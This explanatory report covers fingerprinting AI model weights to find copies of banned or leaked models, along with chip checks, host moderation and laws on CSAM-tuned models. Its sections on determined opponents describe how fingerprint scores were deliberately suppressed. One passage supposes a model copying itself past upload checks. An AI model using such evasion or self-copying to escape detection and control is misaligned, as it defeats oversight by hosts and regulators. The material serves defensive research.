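The two researchers tested modelDNA on 15 published models whose developers had documented their origins. They set two aside because they expected the tool to give no clear answer, and compared the other 13 with eight possible parents. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13. It also made 107 comparisons between unrelated models, and none reached the score of 0.90 needed for a match.

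The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66. The 0.66 contradicts Bin Adil and Aamir's statement that no score fell between 0.50 and 0.90, but the two groups are still far apart.

The tool was less reliable at describing how two models were related. It classed one fine-tune as a quantised copy because the training had changed the weights so little, and it could identify only the family of a merged model. One of the two models set aside had 48 layers instead of its parent's 32, and the tool found no match for it. The other used a compressed format that the tool couldn't fully read, but the tool still ranked the right parent first.

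A test this small could easily miss an error rate that would cause serious problems on a large site. If 2.8% of comparisons between unrelated models produced a false match, a test of 107 comparisons would produce no false matches about 5% of the time. At that rate, comparing 2.9 million repositories with one banned model would produce about 80,000 false matches. The true rate may be far lower, but 107 comparisons are too few to establish that.

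Merged models need an extra step because they have several parents. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so the sampled weights combine in roughly the same proportions:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here y is the sample from the merged model, x₁ and x₂ are samples from its parents, and α₁ and α₂ are their shares, which add up to 1. The parents are often fine-tunes of the same base and therefore almost identical, so the tool uses each one's differences from the base. The creator of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and modelDNA estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

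This works only with a list of possible parents, and even then the tool labelled the Monarch result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. A host that found a banned model in a merge would also have to decide how large that model's share must be to justify removing the merge.

### When the weights are in a different order

Comparing weights position by position works only if the positions in the two models still correspond. The hidden units inside a neural network have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with all their connections, moves their weights to different positions but doesn't change the model's answers, just as sorting a column of numbers doesn't change its total.

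Thakur and Khoury tested how reordering hidden units affects a fingerprint, using fine-tuned versions of the language models Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity between each fine-tuned model and its base fell by between 0.93 and 0.99, a loss of about 95% of the signal. Their own measure, the centred residual signature, changed by less than one ten-millionth.

The method multiplies two matrices from the same block of the model. W_in carries information to the hidden units, and W_out carries it onward. Each entry in the product M = W_out W_in is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, so reordering the units doesn't change M.

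The product alone is a poor fingerprint, because training gives models of this type a similar pattern along the diagonal of M whether or not they are related. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the part that they have in common:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score for two models is the average cosine between the R matrices of their corresponding blocks. Related models usually score close to 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

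In a test with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which was trained on about 500 billion more tokens (words or parts of words), scored 0.336. It was still easy to recognise, because none of seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004. The method requires two models with the same number of layers and width, and it can't show which came first.

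### Spectral and trajectory methods

Spectral methods handle reordering by using a matrix's singular values, which stay the same when rows or columns swap places. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) combine these with eigenvalues, a related set of numbers for square matrices. They take both from the first eight layers to get a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers, whatever the size of the model. To compare two models, they add up the differences between the fingerprints and count a total below 24 as a match.

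In Zhang and colleagues' main test, models derived from Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 2 7B had distances below 21, and unrelated models had distances above 34. One version of Llama 2 from which developers had removed large parts came much closer to the limit of 24, at 23.25. Zhang and colleagues chose that limit after seeing the main results, so the method may make more mistakes on new models.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried to tell how closely the models in more than 110 pairs were related. Their first measure, Trace, squares the singular values in each layer, adds them up, and compares how the totals rise and fall from layer to layer in the two models. Pairs of independently trained models scored lowest, pairs of different sizes from the same series scored higher, and pairs with the same base scored close to 1.

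Trace barely distinguished models with the same base, so Chen and colleagues added a measure of the directions in which the matrices stretch their input. On this measure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of a dataset and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it.

This difference matters if the banned model is a fine-tune of a popular, lawful base. A fingerprint that detects common ancestry would also match every harmless model built on that base. The second measure might help, but Chen and colleagues used it to see how far models had moved from their base, which is a different task from identifying the descendants of one particular fine-tune.

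In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the model on 200 short texts instead of only reading its weights. They record how much each layer changes the model's internal state, how this amount varies from one layer to the next, and how far the state moves in total.

Comparing models' internal states directly proved unreliable, because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. Seven unrelated models had similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80, while an earlier method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated.

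The researchers then compared 14 source models with a pool of 56, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. They left quantised models out of the position-by-position comparison because that method doesn't work on them.

| What the method compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected | Fingerprint size for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 100% | 26,703 MiB |
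| Combinations of weights that don't depend on order | 93.9% | 100% | 384 MiB |
| Internal states (three methods) | 100% | 0% to 28.6% | 0.008 to 3.1 MiB |
| Changes from layer to layer (Tang and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 0.07 MiB |

Different teams can report very different results for the same method. For the position-by-position method, Tang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9996 between Llama 2 7B and WizardMath, a fine-tune for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues, citing an earlier study, give 0.025 for what appears to be the same pair. The teams may have used different files or prepared them differently, but a gap this large is a good reason to wait for an independent comparison before choosing a method.

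Tang and colleagues' method performed best in their own test, but it requires running every suspect model, which can take expensive hardware. modelDNA needs only an ordinary computer.

### Tests against a determined opponent

Someone who wants to disguise a model can alter it specifically to lower its fingerprint score. Three of these teams tested their own methods against such alterations.

Zhang and colleagues assumed the opponent knew exactly how their fingerprint worked. The attacks badly damaged Llama 2 7B's language ability, but its distance from the original stayed below 17, well within the limit of 24. An attempt to make it look like Qwen2.5-7B left it at a distance of about 53 from Qwen and only 6 from Llama. These results are encouraging, but attacks that ruin a model may be crude, and a more skilful opponent might do better.

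In Tang and colleagues' test, the opponent knew the method but not the 200 secret texts. Similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible score, on texts the opponent had chosen, but stayed above 0.5 on the secret ones. The method's resistance therefore seems to depend on keeping the texts secret. Secrecy would be difficult for a shared list, because the organisation running it would have to give the texts to every participating company or run all the checks itself. Microsoft had a similar problem with PhotoDNA, whose software eventually leaked.

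Thakur and Khoury tested deliberate suppression only on a very small network. The opponent lowered the score to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5% loss in performance, and reliably below that level with a 12% loss. The result may not apply to large language models, but 1.5% is a small loss for an opponent trying to escape detection. The fingerprint still worked in the other two tests.

Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that modelDNA can withstand an opponent with the resources to retrain a model. They also cite published attacks that defeated earlier fingerprints researchers had thought robust. The three teams each designed the attacks on their own method, so tests by outsiders would be more convincing.

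### Distillation leaves no trace in the weights

Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. Thakur and Khoury distilled three small language models. The new models' answers became more like the originals', but their weights scored an average of 0.002 against the originals', about the same as the 0.003 for independently trained models. Fine-tuned, quantised and pruned descendants all scored at least 0.855.

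The term "distilled" can be confusing because the Chinese developer DeepSeek also uses it for Qwen and Llama models that it fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 model. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint matched three of these to the Qwen or Llama models they came from, with distances below 5. The matches came from the weights that DeepSeek had reused, so they are no evidence that R1 was the teacher.

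A distilled model is a new file, like a newly generated image, so it won't match anything on a list of known files. Distilling a model takes much more work than generating an image, and the new model may not learn everything the old one could do. But if it does learn the ability that led to the ban, it will still have that ability after every copy of the original weights is removed.

### Recognising a model from its outputs

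When a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't inspect its weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by the tokens they predict. It gives each model 250 fixed prompts and lists the model's 20 most likely next tokens for each one. The similarity between two models on a prompt is the number of tokens that appear on both lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two lists. If the models share 12 of their 20 tokens, the lists contain 28 different tokens, and the similarity is 12/28, or 0.43.

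Wu and colleagues tested 32 models. For most of their results, they used predictions from a layer shortly before the output, which requires access to the weights. The average similarity was 0.22 between models with no known relationship and 0.39 between fine-tunes and their base models. But similarity reached 0.48 between models that shared training data and no weights. A high score is therefore weak evidence that one developer copied another's model, because it may mean only that both used the same text.

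The researchers also searched for the base models of five DeepSeek distillations among 33 candidates. The right base ranked first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative from the same developer. R1, the teacher, was not among the models tested, so this doesn't show whether outputs could reveal a distilled model's teacher.

The method also worked on final outputs. It scored a pair of models from the same family higher than a pair from different families about 90% of the time, or 87% when it used only the five most likely tokens. These scores could help an investigator decide which models to examine more closely, but blocking models on this evidence alone would cause far too many mistakes.

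### Testing what an image model can do

A host could also test what a model does, regardless of where it came from. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a paper led by the MIT graduate student Vinith Suriyakumar, describes a way to recognise image models tuned to produce CSAM. Testers usually ask an image model for images, but the law restricts generating this material, even for a test.

Gaussian probing is a method for classifying LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular subject or style. It feeds random noise into the model and measures how the add-on changes the model's internal response. A classifier then predicts from that change what kind of add-on it is, so nobody has to generate an image.

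In their test, the method recognised all the CSAM-tuned add-ons for three image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. For the first two, it wrongly flagged less than 1% of add-ons for ordinary, non-sexual images. A classifier that used the raw weights did worse when it had few examples to learn from, ranking a CSAM-tuned add-on above another kind between 68% and 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another paper, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), whose authors had support from the UK AI Security Institute, also addresses this problem.

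As with Amazon's scan of training data, most flags could still be wrong on a large site where CSAM-tuned add-ons are rare. People would have to review the flags. They couldn't lawfully generate images to settle a doubtful case, so they would need other evidence, such as the add-on's description or its training images.

MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* suggests that hosts could use the technique to remove models or block them at upload. Suriyakumar says there that platforms and police can now test "whether a model is capable of generating CSAM". The experiment supports a narrower claim. It identified add-ons tuned to generate CSAM, but a general image model may be able to do so without an add-on. According to MIT News' *Ghassemi research*, the researchers hope to find out whether the method can also detect harmful abilities in base models.

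A classifier that tests what a model does could, in principle, recognise a distilled model or one that nobody has listed. But it needs examples of models with the banned ability, and a new ability would probably require new examples. This makes it more like an image classifier than a hash list.

### How weight fingerprints compare with image hashes

| | PhotoDNA | Weight fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
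| Size of one fingerprint | 144 bytes | 4,096 numbers for SELF, about 1.5 MB for modelDNA |
| Time to compute one | Under 2 milliseconds, by the 2008 requirement | About 2 minutes for modelDNA |
| Entries on a list | 12.1 million at NCMEC | 37 in modelDNA |
| Unrelated pairs tested | About 20.5 billion | 107 for modelDNA, 672 for the trajectory method |

Size and speed should not be serious obstacles. A modelDNA fingerprint is about 10,000 times as large as a PhotoDNA hash, but all 37 fingerprints take up only 57 MB. Each check takes two minutes, which is slow, but there are far fewer models than photographs. At that speed, a hundred computers would take about 40 days to scan 2.9 million repositories.

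A list of banned models could also be much shorter than a list of images. One entry for a base model can cover its fine-tunes, its quantised copies and some of its merges, whereas Facebook had to find more than 800 distinct versions of the Christchurch video.

The false-match rate is much less certain than PhotoDNA's because the tests were so much smaller. Tang and colleagues found no false matches among 672 pairs of unrelated models, but a method that wrongly matched one such pair in 220 would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result. A much larger test would be difficult because researchers can easily collect 200,000 photographs but not 200,000 independently trained models.

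Weight fingerprints don't need to be as accurate as image hashes, though, because hosts would make far fewer comparisons. Checking 2.9 million repositories against 37 entries takes about 107 million comparisons. If one in a million gave a false match, the host would have about 107 to review, which a small team could manage.

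## Where model weights could be stopped, and who would have to agree

A weight fingerprint is useful only where someone can read the weights and act on a match. PhotoDNA covers a large share of the photographs people share online because a few big platforms handle them. Model weights also pass through a few big companies, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep and run them entirely on a private computer.

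| Checkpoint | What could be compared | Who would have to agree | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosts | Weight files, at upload or later | Hugging Face and its competitors | Copies that people have already downloaded, and hosts that don't check |
| Cloud providers | Files in storage, or weights running on rented chips | Cloud companies and their customers | Models on privately owned machines or with other providers |
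| File-sharing networks | The cryptographic hash that identifies each shared file | Police, since no company can block the file | Altered copies, and people whom police don't trace |
| Private machines | Files on a device that officers inspect | Legislators, courts and police | Every device that nobody inspects |
| Chips | A record of the weights in memory, or a certificate checked before a model loads | Chipmakers and the governments that regulate them | Chips without the check |

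### Hosts, clouds and private machines

Model hosts are the easiest place to start, because most of their files are public and Hugging Face alone had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. Outsiders can check these files too, and the scanner built by Bin Adil and Aamir needs no help from the uploader. Volunteers using less convenient tools have exposed copied models, as in June 2024, when they showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. But these investigations happened only because someone with the right skills had spare time.

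In its post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compares model-tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, since people can evade them with some effort but they can still be useful. The institute thinks the main barrier is likely to be getting distribution platforms to build them in. This view may be slightly optimistic because the published tests included few unrelated models, but a host could run a trial now and have staff review the matches.

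A host that removes a model stops new downloads from its own site but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale (2024) note in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the site's most popular repositories each reported 40 to 60 million downloads in the previous month, while the whole site had about 18 million visits a month. Software probably fetches many of these files repeatedly, so download counts don't show how many people have a copy, and even the host can't tell how many copies exist.

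Cloud providers rent out storage and the chips that large models need. They know who pays the bill, and they could compare stored weights with a list as they would photographs. Customers would have good reason to object, because a company's own weights may be its most valuable secret. In the United States, a law ordering the scanning would also raise the same constitutional problem as compulsory scanning of email. A cloud check also can't find a model that runs on its owner's hardware. The quantised copy of Mistral 7B in Bin Adil and Aamir's example takes up 4.4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

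Police could search peer-to-peer networks for the hash of a banned model, as they do for listed abuse files, and trace the people offering it. They would first need a law making it a crime to share or possess the model.

Inspecting private machines is possible on a small scale. Britain's Border Force can scan a phone or laptop for files in CAID, the police database of abuse images, in about 15 seconds. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that the Act lets officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains such material. In trials with travellers' consent, officers examined 44 devices and obtained useful intelligence from 70% of them. The factsheet doesn't explain how officers chose the travellers, so this rate can't be applied to all travellers.

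A similar scan could look for listed weight files. But people rarely need to carry a model across a border when they can download it on the other side. Finding most private copies would require software that searches everyone's computer, which would raise, on a larger scale, the same objections as client-side scanning of phones.

### Checks built into chips

Every copy of a model needs chips to run, wherever the file came from. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using this fact to verify that companies follow agreed rules on training large models. The system has three parts:

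1. Firmware, the software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The company keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Authorities monitor the supply of specialised chips, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.

The saved record could be a cryptographic hash of the weights instead of the weights. An inspector would then ask the company for the weights, hash them and compare the result with the chip's record. The hash's sensitivity to tiny changes is useful here because it would expose a company that handed over different weights from those on the chip.

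This differs from finding copies of a banned model. To catch fine-tuned and quantised copies, the firmware would have to record something closer to a weight fingerprint. Shavit designed the system to exclude consumer devices and to keep companies' models and data confidential. These limits make the proposal easier to accept, but they also mean it would not detect someone running a small model at home.

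A 2026 proposal would prevent graphics processors from loading a model that lacks a safety certificate. The idea comes from the web, where browsers check a site's certificate before treating the connection as secure. The check would be part of Nvidia's driver software and might apply only to models above a certain level of danger.

A certificate scheme lets through only files whose hashes have been approved, so it would stop an altered copy of a model that could get past a list of banned files. Harmless altered models would also be stopped until someone approved them. Spending one hour examining each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories would take about 1,600 years of full-time labour. Covering only the most powerful models would greatly reduce the work, but someone would first have to identify them.

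Nobody yet has a reliable way to certify that a model is safe. A certificate could instead confirm that the weights are exactly those the developer released, but this would block every version modified by researchers and hobbyists as well as malicious ones. Nvidia would also have to sell chips that block some of its customers' work, and it has little commercial reason to do so unless governments require it. Older chips could still run large models, though less efficiently, and a competitor in a country outside the scheme could sell new chips without the check.

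### How hosts have judged models so far

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, let the company remove any content that concerned it but included little else about moderation. A year later, the company had to decide what to do with GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale recount that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for far-right hatred. He let a chatbot based on the model post there more than 30,000 times, and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

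Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people run it with a click. Staff later decided to block it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and could just as well help researchers detect hate speech.

The company then wrote more detailed rules. A policy of August 2022 had clear guidelines for comments, but for models and datasets it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 a new version applied the same restrictions to everything on the site. Restricted content includes all sexual content involving minors, content that promotes weapons development, and anything that violates the law, another party's rights or a licence. Staff may limit access to a model instead of removing it.

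Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a host could act:

- the uploader intended the model for a harmful use
- people have in fact misused it
- people could misuse it, given what it can do

Intent is often the easiest to judge, because a model's title or description may reveal it. Detecting actual misuse requires monitoring activity outside the hosting site. Judging potential misuse requires expert testing, and almost any capable model can do something harmful. A list of dangerous general-purpose models would depend mostly on judgements of potential misuse, which hosts are least prepared to make.

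None of these decisions requires matching, but blocking one repository doesn't stop someone from uploading the same model under another name. The host would need a fingerprint of the model to stop that.

Some developers make users accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model, as the BigCode project did for StarCoder. This gives hosts information that image platforms usually lack. If such a model later proved dangerous, the developer could at least write to the people who had downloaded it directly. The licence may also forbid certain uses and end if someone breaks that rule, but ending it doesn't delete their copy.

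The main European laws fitted these companies poorly when Gorwa and Veale examined them. The heaviest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub claimed 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Hugging Face was probably smaller. A few developers can build products that affect many people, so user counts understate a model host's influence. The draft AI Act treated hosts as neither developers nor users of AI, although market regulators would have some power to order removals.

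### Weights that are already contraband

Governments have begun to outlaw AI models made or adapted to produce CSAM. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. According to the British government's factsheet, offenders sell these models to each other, and the IWF found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

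Section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make or adapt a "CSA image-generator", to possess one, or to supply or offer one. The definition includes programs, electronic information and online services, so it can cover a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act provides defences for:

- people who received the model without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time
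- people who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was
- work to prevent, detect or investigate crime
- Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, when they are carrying out their functions

The government can also authorise organisations to possess such models for testing.

A host that stores one of these models commits no offence under this section if it didn't know what the user had uploaded and removed the model promptly after finding out. Like the American reporting law, this section doesn't require hosts to search.

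The government says these models were legal in Britain before the Act. Gorwa and Veale were less sure. An older law on indecent images already covers data that can be converted into an illegal picture, and they thought some models would qualify. Under the new offence, prosecutors won't have to persuade a court that a model legally counts as an image.

Section 72 may not have taken effect yet. Its official text was still labelled "prospective" in late July 2026, and section 255 of the Act leaves most starting dates to the government. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a guide by the law firm DWF, lists offences concerning "image generators" among the changes in force. But it groups them with the abuse of intimate images, so it may be referring to a different provision.

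The EU is moving in the same direction. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced that Council and Parliament negotiators agreed on 22 June 2026 to update the directive on child sexual abuse. The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* reports that the directive would criminalise designing or adapting AI systems to produce CSAM, and distributing such systems. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) also lists supplying them. These summaries don't mention simple possession, which the British law covers. The deal still needed formal approval from both institutions, after which national governments would have three years to change their own laws.

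Both laws depend on what the model was made to do. CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, which summarises the European Commission's statement, describes systems "specifically designed or adapted" for the purpose. The British factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. A general image model therefore stays legal even if it could produce illegal pictures, and only the version that an offender has tuned becomes illegal.

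A separate, broader change to the EU's AI Act bars companies from putting a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to stop it from generating CSAM or non-consensual sexual images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule can apply to a general-purpose model that wasn't built for abuse. It is unclear what will count as reasonable for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters. The rule also governs only what companies put on the market, and doesn't make every existing copy of a non-compliant model illegal.

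Australia regulates the distributors instead, through the online safety standard that already covers some platforms offering AI models.

A model tuned to produce CSAM is probably the best case for matching weights. It has almost no lawful users, a host has good legal reasons to remove it, and many countries already agree about the images it makes. The list of hashes would still be hard to share, because the organisation running it would need permission to keep the models, just as NCMEC needs permission to keep images. A model that can write software, tutor students and also help someone attack a power grid would have far more defenders. It would also fall outside any law that depends on the maker's purpose.

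### What one surviving copy can do

Suppose a million copies of an abuse image exist and the system removes 99.9% of them, leaving a thousand. If people view each copy about equally often, the removals spare the child in the picture nearly all further viewings. The remaining copies still cause harm, but removing the others was clearly worthwhile.

Suppose the same thing happens to a million copies of a dangerous model, leaving a thousand. Each remaining copy can do everything the original could, and its owner can copy it again at almost no cost. If every holder, including new ones, passed on one copy a month, there would be more than a million copies again after ten months.

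How much the removals achieve depends on how hard people look. If a person has a chance p of finding any particular copy, and there are n copies, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses invented values for p. A determined searcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each copy, and a casual one has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

| Copies that remain | Determined searcher finds one | Casual searcher finds one |
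|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |

Removing 99.9% of the copies would stop nearly all the casual searchers but fewer than half of the determined ones. The formula also treats each person as searching alone, but members of a group share what they find, so only one of them needs to find a copy.

Removal would therefore help most against harms that many people commit with little effort, such as making fake sexual images of classmates, and least against harms that a single skilled group could cause, such as building a biological weapon. But harms of the second kind are the main reason anyone would want to withdraw a general-purpose model worldwide.

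Counting copies can also be misleading because one copy of a model can serve many people. Whoever has it can run it as an online service. Gorwa and Veale point out that it can also be connected to automated systems that spread its output across the internet. An abuse image on one website can also reach many viewers, but it doesn't produce anything new.

All of this assumes that people move the files. If a model could copy itself, upload checks would matter less, because the copy might never pass through a public host. The copy would still need chips to run on, so cloud companies and chipmakers would probably have a better chance of noticing it.

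### Leaks, deliberate releases and substitutes

A leaked model is a better target than one that its developer published. The developer has the original, so it can compute the fingerprint immediately after a leak, or even before one. Hugging Face's rules already restrict content that violates another party's rights, which would normally cover stolen weights. Nobody has built a lawful business on the model yet. Removal has the greatest effect in the first hours, when there may be only a few copies. In the example above, even a determined searcher has about a 1% chance of finding one of ten copies.

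When a developer releases weights deliberately, thousands of people may have downloaded them lawfully before anyone discovers a problem. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's models. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

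The UK AI Security Institute agrees that nobody can roll back an open release, but says closing the download page can still slow the spread. It also suggests the developer could publish a safer replacement, so that people have less reason to keep the old model. A replacement might work with ordinary users, who mostly want the best model available, but it would not stop someone who wanted the dangerous ability.

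Other developers will also keep producing substitutes. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, removing every copy of a leaked frontier model would keep its abilities out of general circulation for about a year at most. For a published open model, the delay could be shorter, since a competitor may already have something similar. A year could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. But the list would then need to cover the substitute too, and somebody would have to persuade that model's developer and users as well.

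Some of those developers would be in countries that don't accept the list. Chinese companies make many of the most capable open-weight models, and a system that only American and European companies joined would have no control over the Chinese companies' own download sites. Unlike with CSAM, governments don't broadly agree on which AI abilities are too dangerous to publish, and a government may see a foreign ban on its leading companies' models as an attempt to hold back a competitor.

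### What a partial system could still do

Matching weights could be worthwhile even if it missed some copies. If the large hosts removed a model and blocked re-uploads, people would have to get it from a stranger, which takes more effort and is riskier because somebody may have tampered with the file. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many people, any one of them can add harmful behaviour, including a hidden backdoor. Many people who would try a model out of curiosity would probably give up.

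Meta's figures on casual sharing of abuse files give this expectation some support. The comparison is imperfect because downloading a large model and learning to run it takes more effort than forwarding a video.

Cloud companies could also make it harder to offer a banned model to the public. A service with thousands of customers needs a lot of chips, a web address and a way to collect payments, and the companies that provide these can refuse. Its operators might block users in one country and continue in others, as some file hosts investigated by Ofcom did with British users, but they would probably have fewer customers and higher costs.

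Hosts that had already agreed on a fingerprint format and a contact point could act within hours of a leak. Otherwise, each company would have to investigate the claim itself, and people can dispute what a similarity score means for a long time, as they did in the public argument about Huawei's Pangu model. Preparation is the part of the system with the fewest objections, and it takes little work because a developer could compute its models' fingerprints in advance and give them to hosts only if needed.

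Fingerprints could help prosecutors too. If police seized a server, a strong match would be good evidence that a model on it came from stolen weights, even if someone had fine-tuned it. The match wouldn't show who stole the weights or whether the server's owner knew they were stolen. For a similar reason, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that weights are statistically consistent with derivation from another model, not that anyone copied them.

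### What it would cost

Researchers would lose the most from a broad ban. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent scientists study the safety of a model close to the frontier, which they can't fully do through a company's online service. Some safety researchers fine-tune a model as an attacker would, to measure how dangerous its release could become, and a fingerprint ought to match the resulting derivative. A ban could exempt approved testers, as the British law does for models that produce CSAM. But that exemption covers a few organisations, while a popular open model may have thousands of research users, many of them students or volunteers who would never apply for permission.

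These controls would also hurt competition. The UK AI Security Institute says open-weight models make the AI market less concentrated, since small companies can adapt them instead of buying access from a large developer. If a base model went on the list, harmless products built on it could match too. Certificates on chips would be harder still on small companies, which can't spread the cost of an approval over millions of customers. Large developers, whose experts would advise on the list, also sell the closed alternatives.

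Host checks intrude little on privacy, because most of the files are already public. The intrusion grows with each step towards private copies, from customers' cloud storage to the memory of their chips and then to their own computers, but the benefit doesn't grow in the same way. Finding the last thousand copies would require searching almost everybody's machines, and the people most determined to keep them would be the hardest to search. For images, governments can at least argue that each private copy is evidence of a crime against a child, whereas most people with a copy of a general-purpose model would have downloaded it lawfully.

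Hosts could therefore reasonably use hash matching to find leaked weights and models tuned to produce CSAM, because few people have a legitimate claim to those files. For other dangerous models, the institute's technical staff put more emphasis on measures taken before release. They consider it especially important to filter dangerous subjects out of the training data and to audit models by giving testers full access to the weights.

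Filtering has had mixed results. In the institute's work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues cite another test on gpt-oss in which filtering didn't work. They also doubt that it can separate abilities as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems.

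An audit can be useful without solving that problem. Developers can also offer a model as an online service first and watch how people use it before releasing it as a download. If they find a dangerous ability during that time, they can withdraw the model without the agreement of any host, cloud company or chipmaker.
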